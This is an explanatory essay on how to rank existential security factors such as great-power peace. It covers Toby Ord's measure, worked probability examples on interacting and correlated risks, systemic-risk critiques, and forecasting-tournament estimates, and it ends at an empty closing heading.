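# Which existential security factors to prioritise, and how the ranking changes with the world

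## What existential security factors are and how their importance is measured

An existential security factor is a condition of the world that lowers the chance of a catastrophe from which humanity could never recover. The usual example is peace between the great powers. The term comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's book about threats to humanity's future, *The Precipice* (2020). Most of the discussion since then has been among longtermists, who hold that people not yet born count no less than people alive now, and so care a great deal about whether humanity gets through the next few centuries. They disagree about which factors deserve money and effort, and any answer can go out of date as the world changes and people learn more about it.

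### The terms

An existential catastrophe is the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest case. Ord described two others in an interview with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*. Civilisation could collapse in a ruined environment and leave people as foragers forever, or a totalitarian regime could irreversibly take over the world. Because the loss must be permanent, a war that killed a billion people but left the survivors able to rebuild would not count. Total existential risk is the probability of an existential catastrophe from any cause in a stated period, which for Ord is usually the next hundred years.

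Existential security is a state in which total existential risk is low and stays low. It has to stay low because risk accumulates. Ord puts the present risk at about one in six per century, and at that rate humanity would have about a 16% chance of lasting ten centuries. Even a steady 1% per century would leave only a 37% chance of lasting a hundred centuries. But if the risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth every century, humanity would have roughly a 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on existential security uses Ord's names for the two tasks this requires, which are "preserving" humanity's potential by reducing the most pressing risks and "protecting" it by virtually eliminating the risks that would come later.

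Some scholars of international relations use "existential security" differently. Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, uses it for a security policy framework that takes the survival of humankind as its core value. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, applies that framework to nuclear weapons and concludes that the main need is to restore relations between the great powers, which is also the condition Ord cares about most.

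EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* defines a risk factor as something that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe, and a security factor as something that decreases it. A risk factor need not be able to cause the catastrophe by itself. Ord's examples of risk factors are great-power war, global economic stagnation, environmental collapse and a breakdown of the international order, and he adds that even the threat of these can do damage by spreading discord or panic. His examples of security factors are peace between great powers, strong institutions for avoiding existential risk, and improvements in "civilisational virtues", his term for traits such as prudence and patience in humanity as a whole. He thinks many ordinary social goods, such as education and prosperity, are probably security factors too.

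A security factor is often the opposite of a risk factor. For example, great-power war is a risk factor and great-power peace is a security factor, and reducing the chance of war increases the chance of peace by the same amount.

### Ord's measure

Ord took the idea of a risk factor from global health, where he worked before he turned to existential risk. Researchers in that field divide the world's ill health by disease, such as cancer or heart attacks, and also ask how much of it would vanish if nobody smoked. Smoking is not a disease, so it does not appear in the breakdown by disease, but it contributes to several of the diseases that do. Tse (2018), in *Risks from great power conflicts*, had compared great-power conflict with tobacco in this way two years before Ord's book.

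The equivalent question about existential risk is how much a factor such as great-power war contributes to it. In an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord imagines a button that guarantees no great-power war in the coming century. Great-power war's contribution is the difference between two estimates of the century's total existential risk, one with whatever chance of such a war the century holds and one with the button pressed and everything else left to run its course.

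In symbols, let R(f) be total existential risk over the century when the factor stands at level f. Then:

- contribution of a risk factor = R(present level) − R(absent)
- room for improvement in a security factor = R(present level) − R(full strength)

Both are measured in percentage points of total existential risk, the same unit Ord uses for the risk from an asteroid or a pandemic. The main attraction of this measure is that it allows a direct comparison between someone who works on asteroid deflection and someone who works on easing tension between China and America. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that effective altruists had been too quick to treat only the first of these as "one of my people".

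The mirror measure is harder to apply. War has a natural zero, but nobody can say what education at full strength would look like, so the figure for education depends on where one sets the maximum. The measure also counts only the improvement still possible, so an institution that already worked perfectly would score zero, even though losing it might be disastrous. Deciding whether to defend such an institution requires a different measure, R(lost) − R(present level), and a factor can rank low on one measure and high on the other.

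### The case of great-power war

Ord works out a figure for only one major factor, great-power war. He puts total existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six, or 16.7%, and guesses that about a tenth of it would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight one another in that time. On that guess, great-power war contributes about one in sixty, or 1.7 percentage points, and ruling out such a war would lower the total to 15%.

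He expects a fall of that order because states at peace would cooperate more on the other dangers and build fewer weapons. His precedent is the twentieth century. The atomic bomb was developed during a great-power war, as he pointed out to Fitch, and the nuclear build-up of the Cold War took place amid great-power friction.

The table lists the figure alongside his other estimates from the same year. "Unaligned AI" means artificial intelligence that surpasses people and pursues goals that conflict with theirs.

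| Risk or factor | Ord's 2020 estimate for the next century | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3 |
| Great-power war, as a risk factor | 1 in 60 | 1.7 |
| Climate change, as a risk factor | 0.1% to 1% | 0.1 to 1 |
| Climate change, directly | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Nuclear war, directly | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |

On these numbers, great-power war matters about seventeen times as much as the direct risk from nuclear war. Each factor's contribution is the effect of pressing only that factor's button. These effects overlap, since a century without great-power war would also have less nuclear war, so adding up the rows would double-count some of the risk.

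Most of a factor's importance comes from its effect on the largest risks. Koehler made this point in the interview, and Ord's remarks about climate change support it. Ord suggested that the strain climate change puts on governments might raise the biggest risks, such as AI and engineered pandemics, by about a tenth. A tenth of his own estimates for those two risks is a little over one percentage point, about ten times his estimate of the direct risk from climate change. He offered this as a sketch and said he would welcome a challenge to it.

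War's contribution can be split into the chance that a war breaks out and the extra risk it would bring. If war affected risk only by breaking out, its contribution would equal the product of the two. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance is one in three. The war would then have to add five percentage points to total risk to produce Ord's 1.7. If the chance rose to two in three, the contribution would double, even though war itself had become no more dangerous. Ord's figure also covers the effects of fearing war, which drives arms-building in years when no war comes, but the split shows how a change in world politics can move a factor up or down a ranking.

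All these numbers are Ord's judgements as of 2020. He says that precision is impossible here, and the tenth isn't based on a calculation. *A critique of The Precipice* doubts that anyone can forecast such unprecedented events well. A reader who thinks Ord's total is ten times too high, but accepts the share he gives to each factor, will get contributions a tenth the size in the same order. Disagreement about the shares can change the order.

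### What "most important" can mean

Suppose two people argue about whether great-power peace should be the top priority. They may be answering different questions.

Someone who wants to know which factor contributes most to total existential risk can use Ord's measure, on which peace scores highly.

A donor deciding where to give a million dollars needs a different measure, marginal value, which is the fall in total existential risk from a little more money or work. Peace does less well on this measure. *Great power conflict*, a problem profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that thousands of people in governments, think tanks and universities already work on war, and that reducing the risk of it seems very difficult. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a million dollars could remove either one part in 100,000 of a factor worth 1.7 percentage points of risk,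 or one part in 1,000 of a factor worth 0.2. Spending it on the second factor would lower total risk about twelve times as much, although that factor is less than an eighth the size of the first.

Ord worried about this confusion. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the idea of risk factors was "a dangerous observation" because it lets people relabel whatever they already cared about as work on existential risk. Education, for example, may well be a security factor, but if almost everything affects a factor and much of the world already works on it, one more person will make very little difference. He feared the movement would drift into generic good works and lose the neglected, specific projects where he thought much of the value lay.

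Longtermists usually judge where to donate by a problem's importance (how much solving it is worth), tractability (how much progress more effort would make) and neglectedness (how little effort it now receives). Multiplying the three gives a rough estimate of what extra effort achieves. Ord's measure of a factor covers only importance.

A deadline can decide which factor to work on first. In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord pointed out that New START, the last arms control treaty between the United States and Russia, would expire in two years and could not be renewed again. Diplomats who wanted a replacement in force by then had to start at once, whether or not arms control was the largest factor or the best use of resources. Slow work can also warrant an early start. Ord considers dealing with immediate threats the most urgent task, but he expects the norms, treaties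 and institutions behind lasting security to take decades, so starting on them late would delay that security.

### When the risk moves and when the estimate moves

In the same talk, Ord gave two reasons, of different kinds, why he now rates the existential risk from climate change lower than he did when he wrote the book. The distinction between them matters for anyone who keeps a ranking up to date.

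One was emissions. Climate scientists had used four standard pathways for the century, and many of the direst predictions assumed the worst one. By 2024, he thought it was clear that the world was heading somewhere between the lower two. He credits the human response to the threat, which had brought emissions below what they would otherwise have been. This was a causal change in the risk itself.

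The other was climate sensitivity, roughly the warming that would follow if carbon in the atmosphere doubled from its pre-industrial level. For forty years the likely range was about 1.5°C to 4.5°C, with roughly a one in six chance that the true figure was higher, and much of the existential risk came from those higher values. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has since narrowed the likely range to between 2.5°C and 4°C, and now thinks it 95% likely that the figure is below 5°C. This is an evidential change, because researchers found evidence that the climate had always been less sensitive than people feared, and the climate itself did not become less sensitive.

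Causal and evidential changes push climate change down a ranking by the same amount if they change the numbers equally, but they call for different behaviour afterwards. Governments can let emissions rise again, so the work that reduced them may need to continue. Better knowledge of the climate's sensitivity doesn't need to be maintained in this way, though further evidence could overturn it. An evidential change also means that the old ranking was mistaken when people were acting on it, whereas after a causal change the old ranking may have been right at the time.

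A single case can involve both a causal change in a security factor and new evidence about its strength. Ord went into the Covid pandemic with a very high regard for the World Health Organization and the American Centers for Disease Control, and he thinks that neither lived up to it. He took this as evidence that a security factor was weaker than he had supposed. One hypothesis he mentions is that these bodies had the necessary skills a generation earlier but lost them over decades in which nobody put them to the test. If so, the factor weakened slowly and unnoticed, and the evidence of this came within months.

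At the end of the talk, Ord gave no new figures but said that climate risk was down, nuclear risk was up, and the changes in pandemic and AI risk were mixed, with no clear direction overall. He did not say how anyone's spending should shift in response. In a working document, *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, the four readers had already asked "How do we rebalance our portfolio in the face of a changing risk landscape?" and noted that the chapter does not address this. In that chapter, Ord advises each person or group to help bring the world's spending into line with an ideal allocation. If the ideal allocation keeps changing, somebody has to decide how often to recalculate it and what happens to people who spent years training for the old allocation.

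## How the value of one factor depends on the others

A factor can rise to the top of a ranking without changing at all, because its value depends on the size of the other risks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only two existential catastrophes are possible this century: an engineered pandemic, with probability a, and a nuclear war, with probability b. If they are independent, so that neither makes the other more or less likely, total existential risk is

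R = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

Humanity survives the century only if it escapes both the pandemic and the war. The chance of this is the product of the chances of escaping each, and the total risk is one minus that product. Adding a and b would slightly overstate the total risk, because it would double-count the futures in which both catastrophes would have struck. The formula treats the two catastrophes as equally bad. *Total existential risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same assumption when comparing risks.

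Three projects could reduce these risks. One would halve the pandemic risk, another would halve the risk from nuclear war, and a general one would improve international institutions and so cut both risks by a fifth. At first, the pandemic risk a is 20% and the nuclear risk b is 5%, so the combined risk R is 24%. Then scientists develop a vaccine that works against almost any virus, which lowers the pandemic risk to 2% and R to 6.9%.

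| Project | Points saved when a = 20% | Points saved when a = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the pandemic risk | 9.5 | 0.95 |
| Halve the nuclear risk | 2.0 | 2.45 |
| Cut both by a fifth | 4.6 | 1.4 |

The nuclear project goes from last place to first, although nuclear war is as likely as before and the project is no better at preventing it. The ranking changes mainly because the pandemic project loses nine tenths of its value, as so little pandemic risk is left to halve. The nuclear project also gains a little value, because preventing a war only helps in futures that a pandemic would not have ended anyway, and those now make up 98% of futures instead of 80%.

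The general project stays second throughout, but this is a weak argument for broad work (work on conditions that bear on many risks) over targeted work on one named risk, because second place depends on how much I assumed the institutions cut each risk. If they cut both risks by two fifths, they would save 9.4 points before the vaccine, almost level with the pandemic project, and 2.7 points after it, more than either rival. If they cut both by a fifth but each risk were 5%, they would come last, saving 1.9 points against 2.4 for halving either risk. With a third independent risk of 5%, they would come first, saving 2.7 points against 2.3.

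Someone who didn't know whether the pandemic risk was 20% or 2% would expect to save more with one of the targeted projects than with the second-placed general project, whatever odds they gave the two figures. But broad work does depend less on any single risk in this example. The general project loses about 70% of its value when the vaccine arrives, and it gains from every further risk it reduces.

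### How much the multiplication matters

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out how to divide a fixed budget among several independent risks to maximise the product of the survival chances. The best choice can be a small increase in a low chance rather than a larger increase in a higher one. Suppose humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6% (9% of 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% of 80%).

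The solution uses a ratio for each risk: the chance of surviving it divided by how much a given sum of money would raise that chance. Spending starts on the risk with the lowest ratio. As the money improves the chance of survival, the ratio rises, and once it reaches the next-lowest ratio, spending goes to both risks. A risk therefore deserves more money if spending reduces it a lot, and also if humanity is unlikely to survive it.

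The researchers then tested whether people allocate money this way. In their first experiment, 783 Americans each divided an imaginary $100 million among three disasters six times, with different numbers each time. They correctly gave more to the risks that money could reduce most. But they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the disasters that humanity was least likely to survive.

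How much this matters for real budgets depends on how high the risks are. When Elga presented the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter, Vasco, pointed out that humanity's starting chance of survival in one of its examples was below 0.1%. He argued that if every risk is at most 10%, one can just add up the reductions. Elga largely agreed. He calculated that a small improvement to a 90% survival chance is worth 10% more than the same improvement to a 99% survival chance, and that the advantage would be about 24% if the 90% were 80%. He added that Ord makes the same point in an appendix to *The Precipice*.

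On Ord's estimates, the effect is minor. He puts the risk from AI at 10%, so removing it entirely would make each percentage-point reduction in pandemic risk worth about a ninth more. That would rarely change a ranking, whereas the reversal in the vaccine example required one risk to fall by nine tenths.

### Correlated risks

Few pairs of existential risks are likely to be independent. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* quotes Ord as expecting "some positive correlation between most pairs of risks". The formula that covers every case is

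R = a + b − (the chance that both would happen)

"Would" is needed because the first existential catastrophe might leave nothing for the other to destroy. The last term is a × b if the two catastrophes are independent, larger if they are positively correlated, and smaller if they are negatively correlated.

Ord recommends that people who can't estimate the correlation do the calculation three times, assuming first that the risks are independent, then that they are fully correlated, and then that they are fully anti-correlated, to see how much the answer changes. With full correlation, the less likely catastrophe would happen only in futures where the more likely one would happen too, so total risk equals the larger of the two risks. With full anti-correlation, no future contains both catastrophes, so total risk is the sum of the two risks. Before the vaccine, the total risk from the pandemic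 and the war is 20% under full correlation, 24% under independence and 25% under full anti-correlation. After the vaccine, the figures are 5%, 6.9% and 7%.

The next table applies the two extreme assumptions to the same three projects.

| Points saved by | a = 20%, correlated | a = 20%, anti-correlated | a = 2%, correlated | a = 2%, anti-correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving the pandemic risk | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
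| Halving the nuclear risk | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Cutting both by a fifth | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1.4 |

The order is the same as under independence, both before and after the vaccine, so someone who trusted the figures for a and b could choose a project without knowing the correlation. Under full correlation, preventing a nuclear war has zero value before the vaccine, because a pandemic would destroy humanity anyway in every future where such a war would occur.

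But the check holds a and b fixed, so it can't show why the risks are correlated. Often they share a common cause. Suppose there is an even chance that relations between the great powers break down. If they do, the pandemic risk is 36% and the nuclear risk 9%. If they don't, the figures are 4% and 1%. On average, the risks are still 20% and 5%, and total risk is 23.4%, barely below the 24% for independent risks. Guaranteeing good relations would cut the total by more than 18 points, to 5%. Halving the chance of a breakdown would cut it by 9.2 points, as much as halving the pandemic risk directly. Great-power relations are therefore an important security factor in this example, but a and b alone don't identify it.

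People's uncertainty about different risks can be correlated even when the catastrophes themselves are not. In a forum post, Jonas assumed that the uncertainties were independent. A reader objected that some unknowns, such as the chance of recovery after civilisation collapses, affect several risks at once. Jonas replied that the uncertainties will often be independent all the same. The reader's example is a good one, though, because anyone who learned that recovery was easier than they had thought would have to lower their estimates of the risk from every catastrophe that works through collapse. Work on quite different problems would then lose value at the same time.

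### Three layers of defence

So far each risk has had a single probability. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, break it into stages, each with its own layer of defence. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to start. Response stops a catastrophe from growing to a global scale. Resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone or leaving survivors who can never recover. Extinction requires all three to fail, so its probability is

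p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that a catastrophe starts, g is the chance that it becomes global if it starts, and e is the chance that it ends in extinction if it becomes global.

Suppose the chances of failure are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Their product is 0.02, a 2% risk of extinction.

| Layer | Chance of failure | Risk after halving it | Risk after cutting it by five points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 0.5 | 1% | 1.8% |
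| Response | 0.4 | 1% | 1.75% |
| Resilience | 0.1 | 1% | 1% |

Halving the failure chance of any of the three layers halves the risk. Cutting a failure chance by five percentage points helps most for resilience, because it halves resilience's chance of failure, from 10% to 5%, but lowers prevention's by only a tenth, from 50% to 45%. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors therefore advise comparing how many times one could halve each layer's failure chance. The strongest layer does not always deserve the money, though, because the cut to resilience may cost far more than the cut to prevention.

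This is consistent with Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, who favour the risks that humanity is least likely to survive, although the two may seem to conflict. A change of a given number of percentage points affects a product most when it changes the smallest number being multiplied. Elga and his colleagues multiply the chances of surviving each risk, which are lowest for the gravest risk, whereas with layers we multiply the chances that each layer fails, which are lowest for the strongest layer.

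Sometimes one layer has almost no chance of working. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, it will almost certainly cause a global catastrophe, so g is close to 1 and money spent on response would be wasted. Finding and deflecting asteroids can still lower c, and securing food production can lower e. Where all three layers have a decent chance of working, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spending on all of them, because the cheap improvements in any one layer run out. They add that this holds only for a fairly large budget. A small budget may run out while the best layer is still the best place to spend it.

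Which factors are useful also depends on how a catastrophe unfolds. In one of their examples, a faulty warning system leads a nuclear power to launch its missiles, and smoke from the war cools the climate until crops fail everywhere. In another, a conventional proxy war escalates to nuclear war, the survivors never rebuild, and a later disaster that an advanced society could easily have avoided kills them all. More reliable warning systems would prevent the first war but might not prevent the second. Food stores could keep people alive through the nuclear winter in the first example, whereas the survivors in the second would need the knowledge to restore their industry.

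Improving one layer also makes improving the others less valuable. If better food supplies cut e from 0.1 to 0.01, this risk falls from 2% to 0.2%. Halving c would then reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points instead of 1, and money meant for prevention might do more good on another risk.

### Factors that need or replace each other

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out interactions between layers and between risks. They give the example of traffic restrictions during a pandemic, which might slow both the disease and research on a treatment. The same restrictions could also accidentally make it harder for a malicious group to attack.

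Economists call two things complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if it makes the other less valuable. Detecting an outbreak and being able to contain it are complements. Suppose health authorities detect 90% of dangerous outbreaks early but can contain only 10% of those they detect, so they stop 9% overall. Raising the detection rate by ten percentage points would increase this to 10%, while raising the containment rate by the same amount would increase it to 18%. If they could contain 90% of the outbreaks they detect, the same improvement in detection would stop nine more outbreaks in every hundred instead of one, making it worth nine times as much.

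Early detection does little good if nobody can act on it. For catastrophes that spread step by step, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise maintaining a permanent capacity to respond, with plans that people can carry out quickly. They also warn against plans that the catastrophe would disable, such as power cut instructions stored only on computers.

Shelters and isolated populations are closer to substitutes, since each could preserve a group of survivors. The philosopher Karim Jebari has proposed permanently staffed underground refuges. Nick Beckstead, a researcher on catastrophic risk, has argued that they would add little, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide some of the same protection. A refuge adds less when that protection is better. If there were a 90% chance that some isolated group would survive, a refuge with an independent 50% chance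 of success would raise the chance that anyone survives by five percentage points. If the isolated groups had only a 20% chance, the same refuge would raise it by 40 points.

Both relationships distort rankings that score factors one at a time. If a country can neither detect outbreaks nor contain them, adding either ability alone achieves nothing, so each scores zero, although the two together might stop most outbreaks. Scoring substitutes separately also undervalues them once they are in place. Suppose two independent refuges each have a 90% chance of saving a group of survivors. Removing either one would lower the chance that somebody survives by only nine points, so each looks dispensable, but removing both would lower it by 99 points.

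People handle products of probabilities badly, so Elga and colleagues suggest that advisers could offer decision-makers several complete budgets, each labelled with its effect on total risk, instead of a list of projects with a risk reduction beside each. This would also help with complements and substitutes, provided that whoever calculates the totals accounts for them.

### Systemic risk

Other researchers object to starting from separate risks. In a report on systemic risk, Lawrence, Shipman and colleagues note that scholars usually study AI, biotechnology, climate change and nuclear war separately, although these can interact. Local shocks can also spread, and slow stresses can wear down the world's ability to withstand a catastrophe.

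Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, offer the most developed version of the objection. They write about global catastrophic risk, for which their rough threshold is the death of a tenth of humanity, and they deliberately avoid the term "existential risk". Their framework has four parts:

- Hazards are the events or processes that could set off a catastrophe, such as an asteroid impact or a nuclear war.
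- Vulnerability is whatever in the world's systems determines how much damage a hazard does.
- Amplification is the process by which a hazard causes far more damage than its direct impact. When a container ship blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, the lost trade ran to billions of dollars.
- Latent risk lies dormant until circumstances change. If governments cooled the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, a sudden halt to the spraying would make temperatures rise very fast.

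One catastrophe can amplify another by disabling the defences against it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate this with the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had caused planes to divert there, and the airport became too congested to keep taxiing planes separate from those taking off. They suggest that two global catastrophes in quick succession could cause extinction in the same way, even if humanity would have survived either alone.

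Arnscheidt and colleagues think the world is becoming more vulnerable because it is more connected, less diverse and more dependent on complicated technology. For example, air passenger numbers rose from two to four billion a year between 2000 and 2019, and a few staple grains, companies and countries dominate food production. They explain the danger of connection by imagining a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one much less likely to fall, but if one falls, they all do. To add some numbers, suppose each loose ladder has an independent 1% chance of falling, and tying them together cuts this to 0.1%. The expected number of fallen ladders drops from 1 to 0.1, but the chance that all hundred fall together rises from effectively zero to one in a thousand.

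Security factors are hard to rank partly because the same condition can help against small shocks and make large ones worse. Trade lets a country with a failed harvest buy food from abroad, but it also lets a failure in a major exporting country spread around the world. Whether closer trade is a security factor or a risk factor therefore depends on which shocks account for most of the existential risk.

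They object that lists of existential risks, including Ord's, confuse hazards with risk. They suggest saying that humanity faces one global catastrophic risk, to which various things contribute. Estimates of the risk from nuclear war and from a volcanic eruption both already include assumptions about food stores, trade and governments' ability to cope, so both would fall if food supplies became more secure. A list doesn't show that the estimates would change together.

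The objection holds for lists, but it is weaker against Ord's measure of a factor, which compares total risk with and without that factor and so doesn't require splitting the total into separate hazards. Both totals are hard to estimate, though. Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that nobody can know the full state of a system this complex, and that people can't agree on the possible outcomes, let alone how likely each one is.

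Their own framework doesn't produce a ranking either. They present it as a way of organising ideas, not as a complete causal model. They concede that talk of a "global system" can hide how unequally its parts contribute to the danger and how much depends on particular people's choices. The trends they cite to argue that vulnerability is growing also have large benefits, and they don't calculate the net effect. They give some reasons to think that humanity might never recover from a catastrophe that killed a tenth of its population, such as the shortage of easily reached fossil fuels for a second industrial revolution, but they also note that survivors could salvage metal from ruined cities.

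Arnscheidt and colleagues recommend searching for leverage points, places where a modest intervention could have an outsized effect on the whole system. Researchers have begun to look for these in climate policy and AI governance, but according to the paper, nobody has yet combined the results across the main sources of risk.

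## Why the estimates behind a ranking are unreliable

The examples so far used assumed numbers. Ranking real security factors requires estimating how likely each catastrophe is, how much a factor changes that likelihood, and how much a given amount of money or work changes the factor. The value of the work is roughly the product of these three estimates, so their errors multiply. If each estimate is double the true value, their product is eight times too high. For some factors, it isn't even clear that strengthening them lowers the risk.

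### How likely each catastrophe is

No existential catastrophe has happened, so we cannot estimate the risk from past frequency. For natural hazards, our survival provides some evidence. Our species has lasted at least 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards had carried even a 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of lasting that long would have been about two in a billion, so the natural risk must be far below 1% per century. We have only about eighty years of such evidence for nuclear weapons, and none for engineered pandemics or advanced AI. Estimates of these risks rest mostly on judgement.

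The largest contest for collecting such judgements was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve predictions, ran it from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with FRI. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about events less than two years away. Participants made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them over four stages.

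Forecasters who correctly predict extinction by 2100 can't be rewarded after it happens. For dates after 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute therefore rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. It also gave prizes for good written explanations. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as an event that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

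The table shows median forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a reader's comment on it, and an EA Forum post. For each single cause, the experts are specialists in that subject.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
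| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The experts' estimates of extinction risk are six to eight times as high as the superforecasters', but both groups rate AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Participants who gave high estimates for one risk also tended to give high ones for the others, so some of the disagreement seems to be about how dangerous the world is in general, which doesn't affect how the risks rank. When FRI asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

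Other comparisons are less stable. Superforecasters thought nuclear war more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe (4% against 2.1%) but less likely to cause extinction. They also rated extinction from nuclear war about seven times as likely as extinction from an engineered pathogen (0.01%). Ord, however, rates engineered pandemics about thirty times as dangerous as nuclear war. His figures cover more than extinction and run to 2120, and FRI asked about engineered pathogens in a separate survey after the tournament, but these differences probably don't explain the whole reversal.

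*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of debate did not materially move either side. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants were looking for evidence to confirm their views, because they would not face embarrassment over a wrong forecast for 2100. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Astral Codex Ten quotes another explanation from Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part. He thought the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions, and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning.

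FRI followed the tournament with a debate among 22 people on AI alone. According to the EA Forum, the worried side put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, FRI's research director, said that participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and largely understood one another, but converged very little. They looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would bring the two sides together, but expected the best of these to close only about a twenty-fifth of the gap.

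The estimates may also depend on who answered and how the question was asked. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and that 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In a parallel survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An FRI employee guessed that the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this. He was probably right, but an effect a thousandth as strong would still exceed the differences in the table.

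The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the short-run forecasts that can now be checked, on 38 of 172 questions. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to this happening so early. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everybody's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

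So far, the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the long-term risks have all been close to zero. FRI had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts to trust, but these results give no reason to prefer the experts' 6% to the superforecasters' 1%.

### How much a factor changes the risk

There is little evidence for estimating how a third world war would change the risk from AI or engineered pandemics. Epidemiologists can measure the effects of smoking by comparing millions of smokers with millions of non-smokers, but researchers studying existential risk have only one world to observe. It has had two world wars, both before any country had a large nuclear arsenal.

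One substitute, which FRI used in its debate on AI, is to ask people how much their estimate of a risk would change if some event happened. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the worried participants would change their estimates a great deal depending on whether two major powers fought a declared war of at least a year by 2030. He suggested that they expected a war to speed up investment in AI. This gives some support to Ord's view that peace between great powers is a security factor, because the participants had thought hard about the largest risk on his list.

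But a conditional forecast of this kind mixes causal and evidential change. The outbreak of war would be a sign that the world was less stable than people had believed. A forecaster could raise their estimate of the risk from AI for that reason alone, even if they thought preventing the war would not change it.

### How much effort changes a factor

This part of the chain is easier to study, because the factors exist now and people can watch them change. Inspectors can count warheads. It is much harder to estimate how many fewer there would be if a foundation had spent another million dollars on arms control, since each treaty has its own history and nobody can rerun the negotiations.

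Forecasts of what effort will achieve can be badly wrong even for well-studied technologies. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. The median superforecaster said 0.32 million tonnes and the median expert said 0.60 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million. Errors of thirty to sixty times would reorder most lists of priorities.

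*A critique of The Precipice*, written by four readers for the Red Team Challenge, first objects that Ord devotes much of his book to the probability of each risk and almost none to its tractability, the extent to which more work would reduce it. Ord accepts that tractability matters, and where nothing is known about it, he advises spending on each risk in proportion to its size. The four readers concede that tractability may be too hard to estimate, but they think some differences are visible in advance. Scientists understand biological risks fairly well, and much of the remaining work is engineering and policy, whereas nobody has a precise account of how an AI catastrophe would unfold.

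They also object that Ord offers several tests of importance with no rule for combining them. They imagine one person who puts AI first because it has the highest probability and might give no warning, and another who puts nuclear war first because it could come sooner and would leave humanity weaker against other dangers. Anyone, including a lobbyist, can choose the test that favours the risk they want ranked first.

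On Ord's measure, one can add the direct risk from nuclear war to its effect on other risks and compare the total with the figure for AI. Timing and warning are harder to include in this comparison. They affect when to act and whether other people will act in time, and any method of weighing them against probability would itself be a guess.

Finally, they object that Ord's probabilities are intuitions. Experts have the same biases as other people and get no feedback on forecasts of unprecedented events, and the four say there is no evidence that forecasting is useful more than about five years ahead. They suggest first building up humanity's ability to survive any disaster, with supplies of food, water, medicine and shelter, and only then using estimates of particular risks. But the first step also requires those estimates. Food stores do nothing against a permanent world tyranny or a catastrophe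 that leaves no survivors, so how much to spend on them depends on how likely those outcomes are.

The four could not agree whether unreliable numbers are better than none. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that decision-makers already rely on forecasts, usually without stating them. Publishing the numbers at least lets people see where they disagree. Whether a very rough number also leads to better choices is partly a mathematical question.

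### How wide errors blur the order

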